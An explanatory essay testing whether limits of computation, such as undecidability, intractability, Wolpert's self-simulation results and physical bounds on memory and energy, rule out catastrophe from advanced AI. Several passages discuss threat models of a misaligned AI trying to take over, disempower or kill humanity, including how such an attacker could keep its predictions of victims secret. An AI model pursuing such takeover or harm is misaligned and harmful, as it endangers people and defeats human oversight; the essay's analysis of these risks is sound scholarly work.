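# Do the limits of computation limit the danger from advanced AI?

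## What the argument claims and which limits it appeals to

The argument from the limits of computation is a reply to warnings that advanced artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe as severe as human extinction. Those warnings mostly concern superintelligence, meaning an AI far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. The reply starts from the fact that an AI system is a computer program. Mathematicians have known since the 1930s that no program can solve certain problems, and computer scientists and physicists have since found many others that a program could solve only with impractical amounts of time, memory or energy. According to the argument, people need not fear a catastrophe that depends on a machine solving such problems.

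Written out as premises and a conclusion, the argument looks like this:

1. An AI system is a computation.
2. Computation has limits that no cleverness can remove.
3. A catastrophe caused by AI would require an AI that exceeds those limits.
4. Therefore AI cannot cause such a catastrophe.

People seldom state it so baldly, and the versions in circulation claim different amounts. An early relative came from Toby Walsh, a computer scientist in Sydney. Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, gave six reasons to doubt that a machine able to redesign itself would set off runaway growth in intelligence. One of them was that no growth in performance makes an undecidable problem decidable, where "undecidable" describes a yes-or-no question for which no single program gives the right answer on every input. His target was narrow. Walsh expected superhuman AI within 30 or 40 years and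 doubted only the runaway. Yampolskiy (2017), in *The Singularity May Be Near*, replied that undecidable problems will indeed stay undecidable, but that a machine need not solve them to count as superintelligent, and that solvable problems exist at every level of difficulty. (Roman Yampolskiy, who works on AI safety, had published much the same list of limits himself a year before Walsh.)

Later writers addressed the catastrophe itself. In Popular Science's *We're told to fear robots* (2018), the psychologist Steven Pinker contrasted real knowers with Laplace's demon, an imaginary being that calculates the whole future from the position and momentum of every particle. He thought that fear of AI rests partly on forgetting that a real knower has to learn about the world piece by piece, by testing explanations against it. La Forte, in *Why Artificial Superintelligence May Be Fundamentally Impossible*,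 reasons that a true superintelligence would have to get a new material right at the first attempt, without laboratory tests, and that only a perfect simulation of the world would allow that. He writes, "Infinite knowledge requires infinite computational scaling, which we know is impossible." But he does not go as far as the conclusion in step 4. He expects machines equal to millions of experts working around the clock, and he thinks they will be enough to upset economies and relations between states.

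*Doomer-Described Artificial SuperIntelligence is an Anti-Science Pseudo-Religion*, an essay in the newsletter Internet of Bugs, comes closest to asserting premise 3 outright. It attacks a claim in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, that a superintelligence which tried to kill humanity would succeed. The essay argues that to be sure of success, the machine would have to predict how people would respond to its attack, then to its next move, and so on, in a system where differences too small to measure soon ruin any forecast. According to the essay, anyone who believes in such a machine believes that it "transcends mathematics, science, knowledge and reality". This is a fair argument that the machine could not be certain of winning, but a much weaker one against the risk of catastrophe, since an attacker with even a one in ten chance of winning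 is dangerous.

Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy and a former adviser in the Trump White House, gives the most careful version of the argument. His essay *2023* (published in 2026) borrows from the scientist Stephen Wolfram the concept of computational irreducibility, the idea that for some processes the only way to learn the outcome is to go through the steps. Ball imagines a dry planet about to gain an atmosphere and rain. He says nobody could work out exactly where its rivers and lakes will lie in 50 years any faster than by waiting 50 years. He concludes that even a misaligned AI (one whose goals conflict with those of its makers) without safeguards would fail to take over the world, because the attempt would involve capital, dealings with systems that are hard to predict, deliberately hidden knowledge, and many procedures with human oversight built in.

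Only one item on that list, the unpredictability of some systems, is a limit on computation. Lack of money is not, and neither is the unwritten know-how inside a chip factory, Ball's example of knowledge that intelligence cannot replace. His conclusion is also milder than step 4. He calls extinction through AI highly unlikely rather than impossible, and he thinks people who misuse AI may well cause catastrophes.

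### Why the dispute is about the third premise

Premise 1 is true of the AI systems now in use because each is a program running on digital chips. Some thinkers deny that the human brain is a computer, but the premise is about AI, so their view does not affect it.

Premise 2 rests on theorems and well-tested physics, and those who fear AI do not contest it. Conn (2015), in *The Superintelligence Control Problem*, reprinted a passage by Daniel Dewey, who wrote on the risks of superintelligence. Dewey grants that physics and computational complexity impose fundamental limits on any intelligent system, but adds that human brains, and whole societies of them, are probably far from those limits. In *Universal Limits on Intelligence*, Raye similarly lists many things that no mind of any kind could do, but ends by predicting that better use of the computers already on Earth could yield knowledge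 nobody has yet imagined.

The conclusion also follows from the premises, provided that "limits" means the same thing in premises 2 and 3. If causing a catastrophe required an impossible computation, AI could not cause one. The argument therefore depends on premise 3, which critics dispute. A reply to Ball on LessWrong, a forum popular with people who worry about AI, is titled *what if superintelligence is just weak*. It objects that "omnipotence or omniscience was never the requirement", because an AI would only have to be better than its human opponents. Karnofsky's *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* argues that even machines with human-like skills would threaten civilisation if they were about as numerous as people and set out to disempower humanity.

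A commenter on the reply to Ball objected that Ball's reasoning, if sound, would also show that humans cannot cause human extinction, since humans too need capital, cannot predict economies and do not know one another's secrets. A reader who thinks a nuclear war or an engineered plague could end the species therefore has a reason to distrust the argument. Ball could answer that humans are also highly unlikely to cause their own extinction deliberately, for the same reasons.

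If premise 3 is false, there is one less reason to rule out an AI catastrophe, but it does not follow that a catastrophe is likely or that anyone will build a machine capable of causing one. The risk still depends on what such machines could do and what people do to prevent a catastrophe.

### Turing machines and the halting problem

Premise 2 relies on a definition of computation that the English mathematician Alan Turing published in 1936. He imagined a machine with a paper tape of unlimited length, divided into squares, and a head that looks at one square at a time. The machine is always in one of a finite number of internal states. For each state and each symbol under the head, a fixed table of rules determines which symbol to write, whether to move one square left or right, and which state to enter next. Some rules make the machine stop. Simple as it is, a Turing machine can run any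 program that a modern computer can, only far more slowly. One such machine, the universal machine, can read any other machine's rule table from its tape and follow it, much as a laptop runs whatever software its owner installs.

A problem is *computable* if some step-by-step procedure that always finishes can solve it, given unlimited time and memory. According to the Church–Turing thesis, a Turing machine can calculate anything a person could calculate by following a step-by-step procedure with pencil and paper. Yampolskiy notes that this comparison assumes the person has unlimited resources, to match the machine's unlimited tape.

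The *physical* Church–Turing thesis is a stronger claim, because it covers all of nature and not only what people can calculate with pencil and paper. It holds that a standard computer could, in principle, reproduce any physical process, including the correct probabilities where quantum mechanics gives only probabilities. Nobody has proved it, and mathematics alone couldn't, since some physical system might do what no Turing machine can, though no one has found such a system.

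If the physical thesis is true, no arrangement of chips or neurons will ever compute anything uncomputable, so premise 2 holds, but no human has ever done so either. If it is false, some exotic device might exceed the limits, and an AI might use it. Walsh allows for machines beyond the traditional models of computation, and Yampolskiy mentions quantum computers and "hypercomputation" as ways round many of the limits. But quantum computers cannot decide undecidable questions, because an ordinary computer can reproduce anything a quantum computer does, though as far as anyone knows it may need vastly more time.

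Turing's standard example of an undecidable question is whether a given program, run on a given input, will eventually stop or run forever. No single program can answer this correctly for every program and every input.

Suppose someone has written a program, H, that takes the text of any program and an input, and always finishes and correctly prints whether that program "stops" or "runs forever" on that input. They could then use H to write a second program, D. D takes the text of a program and uses H to find out what that program would do when given its own text as input. If H prints "stops", D goes into an endless loop, and if H prints "runs forever", D stops. When D is given its own text, it therefore does the opposite of whatever H prints about it. This makes H wrong in either case, which contradicts the assumption that H is always correct, so no such program can exist.

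The proof doesn't rule out confirming that a program stops, which anyone can do by running it until it does. But if a program never stops, running it doesn't settle the question, because even after a billion steps an observer can't tell whether it will run forever or stop later. Computer scientists call such a question *semi-decidable* because a search will eventually confirm every "yes" but may run forever when the answer is "no".

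Turing proved that no single method can determine, for every program, whether it stops, but this doesn't rule out answering the question for a particular program. A program that prints one line and then ends is an easy case. A program that searches for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes is much harder to judge, because it stops only if Goldbach's conjecture, unresolved since 1742, is false. A mathematician or a machine might still settle that case with a proof specific to it.

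### Finite memory

Strictly speaking, the halting theorem does not apply to any computer that anyone has built, because it concerns machines with an unlimited tape, and real machines have a fixed amount of memory. A machine with finite memory can be in only finitely many configurations. If it receives no outside input and returns to an earlier configuration, it will repeat the same steps forever. We can therefore decide whether its program stops by running it for as many steps as there are possible configurations, since a program still running after that must have repeated a configuration and will never stop.

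This procedure always works, but it is almost always useless because even a small memory has too many possible states. One kilobyte, enough for about half a page of text, holds 8,192 bits. Each bit can be 0 or 1, so the memory has 2^8192 possible states, a number with 2,467 digits. A machine that had taken 10^20 steps every second since the Big Bang would have completed fewer than 10^38 steps by now.

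For real computers, then, undecidability becomes *intractability*, meaning that the answer is computable but the time or memory needed grows too fast with the size of the problem to be practical. A question that takes 10^2466 steps is effectively unanswerable. The distinction still matters for premise 2, "No AI can compute the uncomputable", because the limit that real machines face is not absolute. They can sometimes avoid the steep growth in time or memory by settling for an approximate answer or by using special structure in the case at hand.

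### Four kinds of limit

Writers who make the argument tend to treat theorems, hardware and the weather as a single obstacle. *The Structure of Opacity*, an essay on what people can and cannot know by calculation, distinguishes several walls. It is useful to separate four limits when assessing premise 3.

| Kind of limit | What stands in the way | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Uncomputable | No procedure that always finishes is right in every case, even with unlimited time and memory | Telling, for every possible program, whether it ever stops |
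| Intractable | A procedure exists, but its cost grows too fast with the size of the problem | Finding the shortest tour of any given set of cities, with a guarantee that none is shorter |
| Physically too costly | The job needs more matter, energy or time than anyone can supply | Recording the position of each of the roughly 10^44 molecules in the atmosphere |
| Unpredictable for want of exact data | The rules are known, but nobody can measure the starting state finely enough | Forecasting whether it will rain in Paris on a given afternoon next year |

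The atmosphere example shows why intractability and physical cost deserve separate rows. The task is easy by a complexity theorist's standards, because a list of molecules grows only in proportion to their number. It is infeasible because there are so many molecules. An intractable problem, by contrast, can be out of reach even when the instance is small. The investment firm Pebblebed, in *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is* (2025), gives the example of choosing the most valuable selection from a pile of items, each with a weight and a value, to put in a bag that can hold only so much weight. Sixty items allow about 10^18 selections, and each further item doubles the number. There are faster methods than trying every selection, but no known method is fast on every possible pile.

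The bag problem is *NP-hard*, which means that it is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly. Nobody knows a fast method that is exact on all inputs for any NP-hard problem, and most experts think that none exists, though they have not proved it. *10 quick takes about AGI*, a LessWrong post from 2023, points out that a solver may still exploit a regularity in the instance it faces, accept an approximate answer, or avoid the problem altogether. A method that usually gives good answers without a guarantee that they are right or optimal is a *heuristic*, and much of AI consists of heuristics. Walsh concedes this, but adds that heuristics have limits too, and that a superhuman machine will be unable to solve some classes of problems even approximately.

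Some familiar versions of the argument look weaker once the four kinds of limit are separated. La Forte speaks of infinite computing power, but if the physical Church–Turing thesis holds, simulating a lump of new alloy to any stated accuracy takes a finite amount. That amount may be impractically large, and the lump's exact starting state may be impossible to obtain. But these are shortages of computing power and data, and a chemist can make progress against both with a rougher model and a laboratory.

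Ball's river example also combines two difficulties. One is that nobody could survey every pebble on the planet. The other is irreducibility, which means that the steps cannot be skipped but does not rule out a computer carrying them out faster than nature does. A coarse simulation can run through 50 years of erosion in an afternoon and show roughly where the valleys will deepen. Ball knows this and specifies that he wants the exact positions, and on those he is very probably right. That leaves the question of who needs the exact positions, and for what.

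### Three questions to ask of any limit

To find out whether a particular limit supports premise 3, one can ask:

1. What exactly does the limit forbid?
2. Does it bind humans too?
3. Does the dangerous task require what the limit forbids?

The first question is needed because a limit usually rules out less than popular descriptions suggest. The halting theorem rules out a method that can correctly tell, for every program, whether it halts. Hardness results rule out a method that is both fast and exact on every input. Neither rules out a method that is right about most of the programs or inputs people care about.

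The limits in the table apply to humans too, and humans have done a great deal, including harm, without exceeding any of them. A limit that applies to both people and machines therefore cannot by itself show that machines will be harmless or that they will surpass people. Whether machines will surpass people at a task depends on *headroom*, the gap between human ability at the task and the best ability that any physical system could have. Headroom differs from task to task. Researchers have solved checkers, for example, and Yampolskiy observes that once a problem has an optimal solution, there is nothing left to improve.

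The two camps make different guesses about how far AI could surpass humans at intellectual work in general. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which argues that superintelligence built with present methods would probably kill everyone, lists as its first key point that there is no ceiling at the human level. Walsh agrees that nothing suggests humans are near the limit, but sees equally little reason to think the limit is far above them. A commenter on the LessWrong post *superintelligence is not omniscience* illustrates how large the gap might be by imagining an AI that matches the work of 10 trillion unusually smart and conscientious people, each thinking at 100 times human speed. Such a system would not be omniscient and would not violate any theorem. That doesn't show that anyone can build it, and the commenter's confidence that someone eventually will is a forecast.

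Premise 3 depends on the third question, and the answer is sometimes yes. A modern cipher with a 256-bit key has about 10^77 possible keys, too many for any computer to try one by one. As far as anyone knows, a well-designed cipher of this kind has no shortcut that would make it practical to break, though nobody has proved this. Human codebreakers face the same limit, but a thief who wants to read the messages can avoid it by taking the key from the owner's phone or tricking the owner into handing it over. If the thief has only a recording of the encrypted traffic, and the owner has destroyed both the key and the original messages, the only way to read them is to break the cipher. In that case, the limit protects the messages from a superintelligence as well as from the thief.

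## Can a computer simulate the universe that contains it?

In 1814 the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intellect that knew, at a single instant, every force in nature and the position of everything in it. He thought such an intellect would know the future as certainly as the past. This is the demon that Pinker contrasted with real knowers. It could carry out a *perfect simulation*, meaning a computation that gives the exact future state of a system in full detail. Some versions of premise 3 imply that a dangerous AI would need the same ability.

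Laplace's imagined intellect had no body, but an AI runs on chips that are part of the world whose future it would be calculating. This raises a difficulty that doesn't depend on how much computing power is available.

### The infinite regress

A computer that simulates the whole universe one hour ahead must also simulate itself, because it is part of the universe. The simulated computer is simulating a universe that contains a computer too, and so on without end. The work therefore seems infinite, in which case the computer could never finish. A related objection is that the computer, though only part of the universe, would have to reproduce all of it, including itself, and so would have to be more powerful than itself.

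*Implications of computer science theory for the simulation hypothesis* (Wolpert 2024, last revised March 2026) shows that neither objection is sound. Either one, if sound, would make it logically impossible for any machine inside the universe, however large, to simulate the universe perfectly. The simulation hypothesis is the idea that our universe is a program running on somebody's computer. David Wolpert, who studies the physics of computation at the Santa Fe Institute, proves that, on certain assumptions, a universe can contain a computer that calculates the state of that entire universe, including the computer itself, at any chosen later moment. He calls this result the self-simulation lemma.

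### A program that can produce its own text

Wolpert divides a universe into a computer and its environment, which is everything else. Time advances in ticks. If the environment starts in state *w* and the computer starts with program *n* in its memory, the laws of physics determine their combined state, *g*(*T*, *w*, *n*), at any later tick *T*. If the physical Church–Turing thesis holds in this universe, some program can calculate *g*.

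The hard part is choosing *n*. To simulate its own universe, the computer has to calculate *g* for the program it is running, so the program needs a complete copy of its own text. Pasting the text into the program makes the program longer, so the copy is no longer complete. Pasting in the longer version repeats the problem.

The American logician Stephen Kleene found the way out in 1938. A program does not have to store a copy of its own text if it stores a recipe for producing one. A line of English can do the same:

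Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

Anyone who follows this instruction prints that same line. The line is finite, and the quoted half does not contain another copy of itself.

Kleene's second recursion theorem extends the trick to every calculation. Take any calculation *Q* that needs two inputs, some data *x* and the text of a program *y*. Kleene proved that there is a program *e* which, given only *x*, produces *Q*(*x*, *e*). In other words, *e* applies *Q* to its own text without anyone having to supply that text. The proof takes three steps:

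1. For any program *p*, let *S*(*p*) be the text of a new program that, given *x*, runs *p* on the pair (*p*, *x*). Producing *S*(*p*) from *p* is routine editing, which a program can do.
2. Let *k* be a program that, given a pair (*p*, *x*), writes out *S*(*p*) and then calculates *Q*(*x*, *S*(*p*)).
3. Let *e* be *S*(*k*). By step 1, running *e* on *x* means running *k* on the pair (*k*, *x*). By step 2, the result is *Q*(*x*, *S*(*k*)), which is *Q*(*x*, *e*).

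Wolpert lets *Q* be the physics of the universe by fixing the moment *T* and setting *Q*(*x*, *y*) equal to *g*(*T*, *x*, *y*). By the theorem, there is a program, *n\**, that takes the starting state *w* of the environment and calculates *g*(*T*, *w*, *n\**), the state of the whole universe at tick *T* given that the computer in it began with *n\**. If someone loads *n\** into the computer and gives it *w*, it will produce an answer after a finite time. The answer includes the contents of the computer's own memory at tick *T*, when it was partway through the calculation.

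The regress ends because each simulated computer has made less progress than the one simulating it. Suppose the simulation runs at a tenth of the speed of the world. By tick 1,000, the real computer has simulated only the first 100 ticks. When it eventually simulates tick 1,000, the simulated computer has also reached only tick 100 of its own simulation. The computer inside that simulation has reached tick 10, the next has reached tick 1, and the nesting stops there.

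Wolpert's examples include some that he regards as cheating. In a mild case, the computer only counts until tick *T*, then works out from *w* what the environment was doing at that moment. It can easily describe its own memory at tick *T*, because the memory held little besides *w* and the count. In a blatant case, the computer stays blank until *T* and then copies down the state of the world around it. Wolpert excludes the blatant case by requiring the computer to lose contact with its surroundings soon after the start.

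### What the lemma assumes

The lemma needs four things:

- The universe follows computable, deterministic laws. Wolpert also assumes that time comes in discrete steps and that the environment has a finite number of possible states.
- The universe contains a general-purpose computer whose memory can always grow. The memory is finite at every moment, but it never runs out.
- The computer receives as input the exact starting state of everything outside it.
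- The answer may arrive later than the moment it describes.

Wolpert examines what is logically possible and does not claim that our universe meets these conditions. He allows "universe" to mean an isolated region described only down to some level of detail. He accepts that cosmology might prevent any computer in our universe from growing without limit. He leaves quantum mechanics to later work, including the question of whether the no-cloning theorem, which forbids exactly copying an unknown quantum state, would rule out self-simulation in a world like ours.

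The third condition is the hardest for an AI to meet. Even with enough energy and memory, someone would have to measure the rest of the universe without any error. The lemma shows that a perfect simulation of one's own universe is not self-contradictory, but it doesn't remove these practical obstacles. An AI that attempted one would lack the data to begin.

### An answer that arrives after the event

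For forecasting, the delay is the most important of the four conditions. Wolpert proves that a self-simulating computer always finishes later than the moment it simulates. If it finished by tick *T*, its memory at *T* would hold a full description of the universe at *T*, including both the environment and that same memory. The memory would then have to hold all of its own contents plus the state of the environment, which no finite memory can do. Wolpert argues that storing a short program that generates the description would not solve the problem, because unpacking the program would never end.

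He does not work out how long the delay would be. His open questions include how the running time compares with the length of time simulated, and how that ratio grows with the size of the environment. The lemma guarantees an answer in finite time, but the delay could be one tick or a trillion years.

A machine inside the universe therefore cannot use perfect self-simulation to predict its own future. The simulation can only give it an exact record of what has already happened. Faster hardware does not help, because the proof does not depend on speed, and the same limit applies to a person with a notebook.

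This limit does not apply to ordinary forecasting. The contradiction arises only because the description has to include the memory that holds it, so it disappears if the forecast covers something outside the computer or leaves out most of the detail. Astronomers publish the dates of solar eclipses decades in advance, using computers on Earth, one of the bodies whose motion they are predicting. Their models leave out the computers because what happens inside them has no noticeable effect on the Moon's orbit.

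### Predictions that an insider must get wrong

Wolpert (2007) had earlier found a different limit, in *Physical limits of inference*. It concerns single yes-or-no questions and holds however the machine arrives at its answers. Wolpert called anything that answers questions about the world it is part of, whether by observing, predicting or remembering, an inference device. The device has a setting, which determines the question, and gives a yes-or-no answer. The setting and the answer are both physical facts about the universe. The device can infer a feature of the universe if, for every value the feature might have, some setting makes the device answer "yes" exactly when the feature has that value.

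No device can infer every feature of the universe that contains it. Scientific American's *Within Any Possible Universe, No Intellect Can Ever Know It All* gives a question that Laplace's demon cannot answer correctly if the demon is part of the universe. The question is, in effect, whether the demon's reply to it will be "no". If the demon answers "yes", it is wrong because its reply was not "no". If it answers "no", it is also wrong, because its reply was "no".

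In symbols, let *Y* be the device's answer, with 1 for "yes" and −1 for "no", and let the feature be −*Y*, the opposite of the answer. To infer it, the device would need a setting at which *Y* = 1 exactly when −*Y* = 1. But −*Y* = 1 means that *Y* = −1, so the device would have to answer "yes" exactly when it answers "no". The halting proof used the same trick, with a program D that did the opposite of whatever H printed.

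This result depends on hardly any physics. Wolpert (2017), in *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge*, notes that such limits would hold even in a finite universe without chaos or quantum effects, and even for devices that can compute what no Turing machine can. He calls some of the proofs "almost trivial". The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, quoted in Scientific American, thought the limit had always been fairly obvious and doubted that Laplace would have denied it, though he saw some use in spelling out the assumptions.

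This does not conflict with the self-simulation lemma. A self-simulating computer outputs what its memory held at an earlier moment, whereas the demon's question is about the answer it is still giving.

In practice, this limit could matter when someone hears a prediction and can act on it. If a person has resolved to do the opposite of whatever an AI announces, the AI cannot announce a correct prediction of that person's choice, however much computing power it has. But Wolpert's theorem does not rule out the AI predicting the choice correctly and keeping the prediction secret, and an attacker seldom has a reason to tell the victim what it expects the victim to do. The theorem lends some support to the narrower point in the Internet of Bugs essay that no machine could be certain of winning, since its opponents might discover its forecasts and act to falsify them.

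### The claim that no algorithm can reproduce the universe

Wolpert's lemma depends on physics being computable. In *Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything*, Faizal, Krauss and colleagues (2025) argue that it is not, so no computer, inside the universe or outside it, could simulate our world. They consider a theory of quantum gravity, from which physicists hope to derive space and time themselves. They treat such a theory as a formal system, which consists of a language, a finite list of axioms and mechanical rules for deriving theorems, and then apply results by three logicians to it.

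Kurt Gödel's 1931 result is the best known. *Spacetime singularities and incompleteness* (2026) states that it applies to any formal system that contains no contradiction, can express elementary arithmetic, and has theorems that an algorithm can list. In any such system, some true statements of arithmetic have no proof. Gödel also showed that the system cannot prove its own consistency. Alfred Tarski showed that it cannot define, in its own language, what makes its statements true.

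Gregory Chaitin's theorem concerns *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that prints a given string of symbols. A string of a million 7s has low complexity, while a string of a million random digits almost certainly has high complexity. Chaitin proved that every such formal system has a threshold and cannot prove that any specific string's complexity exceeds it.

Faizal and colleagues conclude that no algorithm can determine some physical facts, and they suggest the exact microscopic state of a black hole as an example. They cite undecidable problems already found in physics. For instance, no algorithm can tell for every possible quantum material whether there is a gap between its lowest energy and the next one up. To complete the theory, they add an "external truth predicate", in effect a catalogue of truths that no program could generate, and a non-algorithmic way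 of recognising those truths. They hold that nature itself contains both. They also draw on a disputed argument by J. R. Lucas and Roger Penrose that human mathematicians can grasp truths no program can prove. Because a simulation is an algorithm and would leave out the extra truths, they call the simulation hypothesis "logically impossible rather than merely implausible".

### Running a process without being able to prove things about it

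Faizal and colleagues' main mistake is to treat Gödel's theorem, which limits what a theory can prove about a process, as a limit on what a computer can run. Redden (2025) identifies this mistake in *Provability vs. Execution*, a short paper written as a personal project.

Redden's example is the Game of Life, devised by the mathematician John Conway. It takes place on an endless grid of cells, each alive or dead. At each step, a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. From a suitable starting pattern, the grid can carry out any computation that a Turing machine can. As a result, no program can tell, for every starting pattern, whether the pattern will ever settle down. Yet a child can work out the next step by counting neighbours, and a computer can work out millions of steps, without either of them knowing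 whether the pattern will settle down.

A universe could likewise follow computable rules from one moment to the next while some truths about its long-run behaviour had no proof in any theory its inhabitants wrote down. To show that a computer could not simulate our universe, one would need evidence that getting from one state to the next depends on the answer to an undecidable question. Faizal and colleagues offer no such evidence. The proof about energy gaps, for example, is about idealised materials that extend for ever. A real sample is finite, and in the models used for that proof, a program with enough time and memory could calculate the energies of any finite piece to any desired accuracy.

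Redden overreaches in one place, by using the Church–Turing thesis to explain why nobody has built a device that can compute more than a Turing machine can. Whether the thesis holds in nature is the point in dispute, so it is safer to say that nobody has found such a device.

Faizal and colleagues also wrongly claim that every sentence whose complexity exceeds Chaitin's threshold is undecidable. One counterexample is the statement that a particular number with a million random digits equals itself. No short program prints the statement, but its proof takes one line. Wolpert states the limit correctly when he says that nobody can prove that a string has such a high complexity. More seriously, Faizal and colleagues assume their conclusion. They define their truth predicate so that no program can list the truths in it, and then suppose that the universe embodies it. Someone who thinks that physics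 is computable has no reason to accept that assumption.

Khan (2026), in *Discussion on the Faizal–Krauss–Shabir–Marino Argument about the Theory of Everything*, defends the paper in the journal that published it. Khan has previously written with two of the four, and they thank him in the original paper. He proposes that non-algorithmic understanding belongs to nature itself, as something like consciousness that operates outside space and time, and that human insight is only a local instance of it. This would answer the complaint that the theory makes the universe depend on human minds. But Khan does not answer Redden's objection, because he names no measurement whose result a program could not reproduce.

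Redden therefore refutes the argument but does not prove the physical Church–Turing thesis. Wolpert's lemma is easier to defend because it is conditional on that thesis and his other assumptions.

### What this means for an AI that approximates

Even if Faizal and colleagues are right, engineers' programs would still predict the load on a bridge and the path of a spacecraft as well as they do now, because they already work in this universe, whatever its nature. An AI that planned with such programs would plan just as well as before. It might even become more capable if someone built hardware that used nature's uncomputable processes.

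If Wolpert's assumptions held in our universe, an AI would gain very little. It would need the exact state of everything around it, and could then compute an exact description of a moment that had already passed. For nearly any purpose, harmful or not, an approximate answer that arrives in time is more useful. Someone planning to breach a dam would need to know roughly how much force its gates can bear, not the positions of the atoms in the steel or the state of the computer doing the calculation.

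Approximation does not help a forecaster answer the demon's question, because a yes-or-no answer cannot be approximately right. But that question arises only when the forecast affects the outcome. A more common obstacle is that approximate forecasts stay useful only while small errors in the starting data stay small. Such errors stay small for dams, and for eclipses over a few decades, but they grow quickly in many other systems.

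## What a simulated Earth would cost, and how far machines are from physical limits

Wolpert's proof that a computer could simulate its own universe assumes the computer has as much memory and energy as it needs. Real computers face physical limits on memory, energy and speed. These limits make some simulations impossible, but they also let us estimate how much computing power a machine could have.

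### Three physical bounds

The Bekenstein bound, which the physicist Jacob Bekenstein derived from the study of black holes, is the most information that a region of space can hold. A sphere of radius *R* that contains energy *E* can hold at most

2π*RE* / (ħ*c* ln 2) bits,

where *c* is the speed of light and ħ is the reduced Planck constant, about 10^-34 joule-seconds. The energy includes what is locked up in mass, by Einstein's *E* = *mc*². For a ball with the size and weight of a human brain, the bound is about 10^42 bits. For comparison, Sharma (2026), in *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale*, puts all the digital data in the world in 2024 at roughly 2×10^23 bytes, or about 10^24 bits.

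Landauer's principle sets the minimum energy needed to erase one bit at *kT* ln 2, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the temperature above absolute zero. At room temperature this is about 3×10^-21 joules. The limit exists because the laws of physics never merge two different states into one. When a computer resets a memory cell that held either 0 or 1, the difference between those states must pass into the random motion of nearby molecules as heat.

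The principle applies only to erasing bits. Lloyd (2000), in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, points out that a reversible operation, such as swapping 0 and 1, need not give off any heat. He adds that Charles Bennett showed in 1973 how to build any computation from such operations. But real computers make errors, and correcting them means erasing bits, so some heat is unavoidable in practice.

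The Margolus–Levitin bound limits how fast a system can compute with a given amount of energy. A system with average energy *E* needs at least πħ/(2*E*) seconds to change from one state to a clearly different one, so it can perform at most 2*E*/(πħ) simple operations per second. Splitting the work among more processors does not raise this maximum, because each processor then has less energy and runs more slowly.

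### Simulating everything at the finest scale

In *Astrophysical constraints on the simulation hypothesis for this Universe*, the astrophysicist Franco Vazza (2025) used these bounds to argue against the simulation hypothesis. He asked what resources someone in a universe with our physics would need to simulate ours.

Vazza first considered simulating the whole visible universe down to the Planck length, about 1.6×10^-35 metres, where physicists expect present theories of space to fail. The Bekenstein bound gives 3.5×10^124 bits of data for this simulation. Assuming a computer as cold as empty space, 2.7 degrees above absolute zero, Vazza used Landauer's principle to calculate that writing those bits once would take 8.9×10^101 joules. That is about 10^30 times all the energy in the visible universe, including its mass. A reversible computer might avoid using much of that energy, but the data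 would still fill the capacity of a universe like ours.

He found that simulating the Earth alone at the same scale would take about 10^75 bits. Writing them would use as much energy as you would get from converting all the mass of a globular cluster, a dense ball of several hundred thousand stars, into energy. Each step of the simulation would use about as much again.

This second figure is harder to accept as a minimum. The Earth has roughly 10^50 atoms, so 10^75 bits allows 10^25 bits per atom. The Bekenstein bound gives the most information a region could hold, which can be far more than anyone needs to describe what is in it. Vazza considers this objection, noting that in earlier work he described the large-scale pattern of galaxies statistically with no more than about 10^17 bits. He thinks, however, that an error-free simulation covering every scale would need vastly more. That may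 be right, but his earlier result also shows how much less information an imperfect simulation could need.

### A coarser Earth

Vazza's third case is a coarser simulation of Earth, with just enough detail that its inhabitants' experiments would not reveal that it is simulated. He bases the level of detail on neutrinos, particles that can pass through the whole planet. The most energetic one detected so far has a wavelength of about 1.2×10^-23 metres, and he argues that a simulation coarser than this would get such particles wrong.

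This version needs 1.65×10^51 bits. Writing them once would take as much energy as the Sun gives off in two minutes, and a black hole about a nanometre in radius, with the mass of a large asteroid, could store them. Nobody knows how to program a black hole, but Vazza uses one because he follows Lloyd and takes it to be the fastest computer that physics allows for a given mass.

The simulation would run far too slowly. It has to advance in steps of about 4×10^-32 seconds to follow the neutrinos, so each simulated second takes some 2×10^31 steps. Vazza calculates that the black hole could perform between 8×10^15 and 6×10^17 operations per second on each bit, depending on its temperature. Simulating one second on Earth would therefore take between about 1.3 million and 100 million years. (His preprint gives the lower figure as 14 million years, an error in converting from seconds.) Running the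 simulation in real time would take far more power than all the stars in the visible universe give off.

The result depends heavily on the length of the time steps. Vazza also tries steps of 10^-20 seconds, about the shortest interval anyone has measured in a laboratory. One simulated second then takes between a minute and a few hours.

### Does a simulation need that much detail?

In a commentary with the same title as Vazza's paper, Edge and Brown (2026) objected that he had refuted a claim nobody makes. They explain their case for a wider audience in *Physicists Keep Refuting the Wrong Simulation Hypothesis*. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who gave the simulation hypothesis its modern form in 2003, had already said that simulating the whole universe at the quantum level was infeasible. He required only that the simulated people notice nothing odd. The simulator could leave out the microscopic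 structure of the Earth's interior, represent distant stars crudely, and fill in microscopic detail when somebody used a microscope. Edge and Brown compare this to a video game, which does not calculate the molecules in a wall.

Vazza had partly anticipated them. In the conclusion of *Astrophysical constraints on the simulation hypothesis for this Universe*, he concedes that his limits do not obviously rule out a simulation of one person's brain activity, with everything else a hallucination. But he says that people who share a consistent world and do experiments in it would soon require a detailed model of the Earth. Edge and Brown reply that he asserts this without showing it. In April 2026, Vazza (2026) wrote on Mastodon that he stood by his view and had tested only the versions of the simulation hypothesis that physics can test.

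Edge and Brown are right on the main point. If a detector registers a handful of very energetic neutrinos, a simulator has to get those few events right, but it is not clear why it should run the rest of the planet at the same resolution. In *Vazza Overstates Constraints on the Simulation*, Cannon (2025) also thought the estimates were too high, and *Astrophysical Constraints on the Simulation Hypothesis for This Universe from a Biological Point of View* suggests a simulation that does calculations only when events and observers require them.

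But none of this establishes what the less demanding simulation would require. Edge and Brown think it would almost certainly require far less than any of Vazza's figures, and they cite research that puts the information throughput of human behaviour at about 10 bits per second. That number does not measure the computing needed to produce the behaviour, or to keep a shared world consistent. Bostrom himself made an exception for devices that people design to exploit microscopic events, and the modern world is full of one such device, the computer chip.

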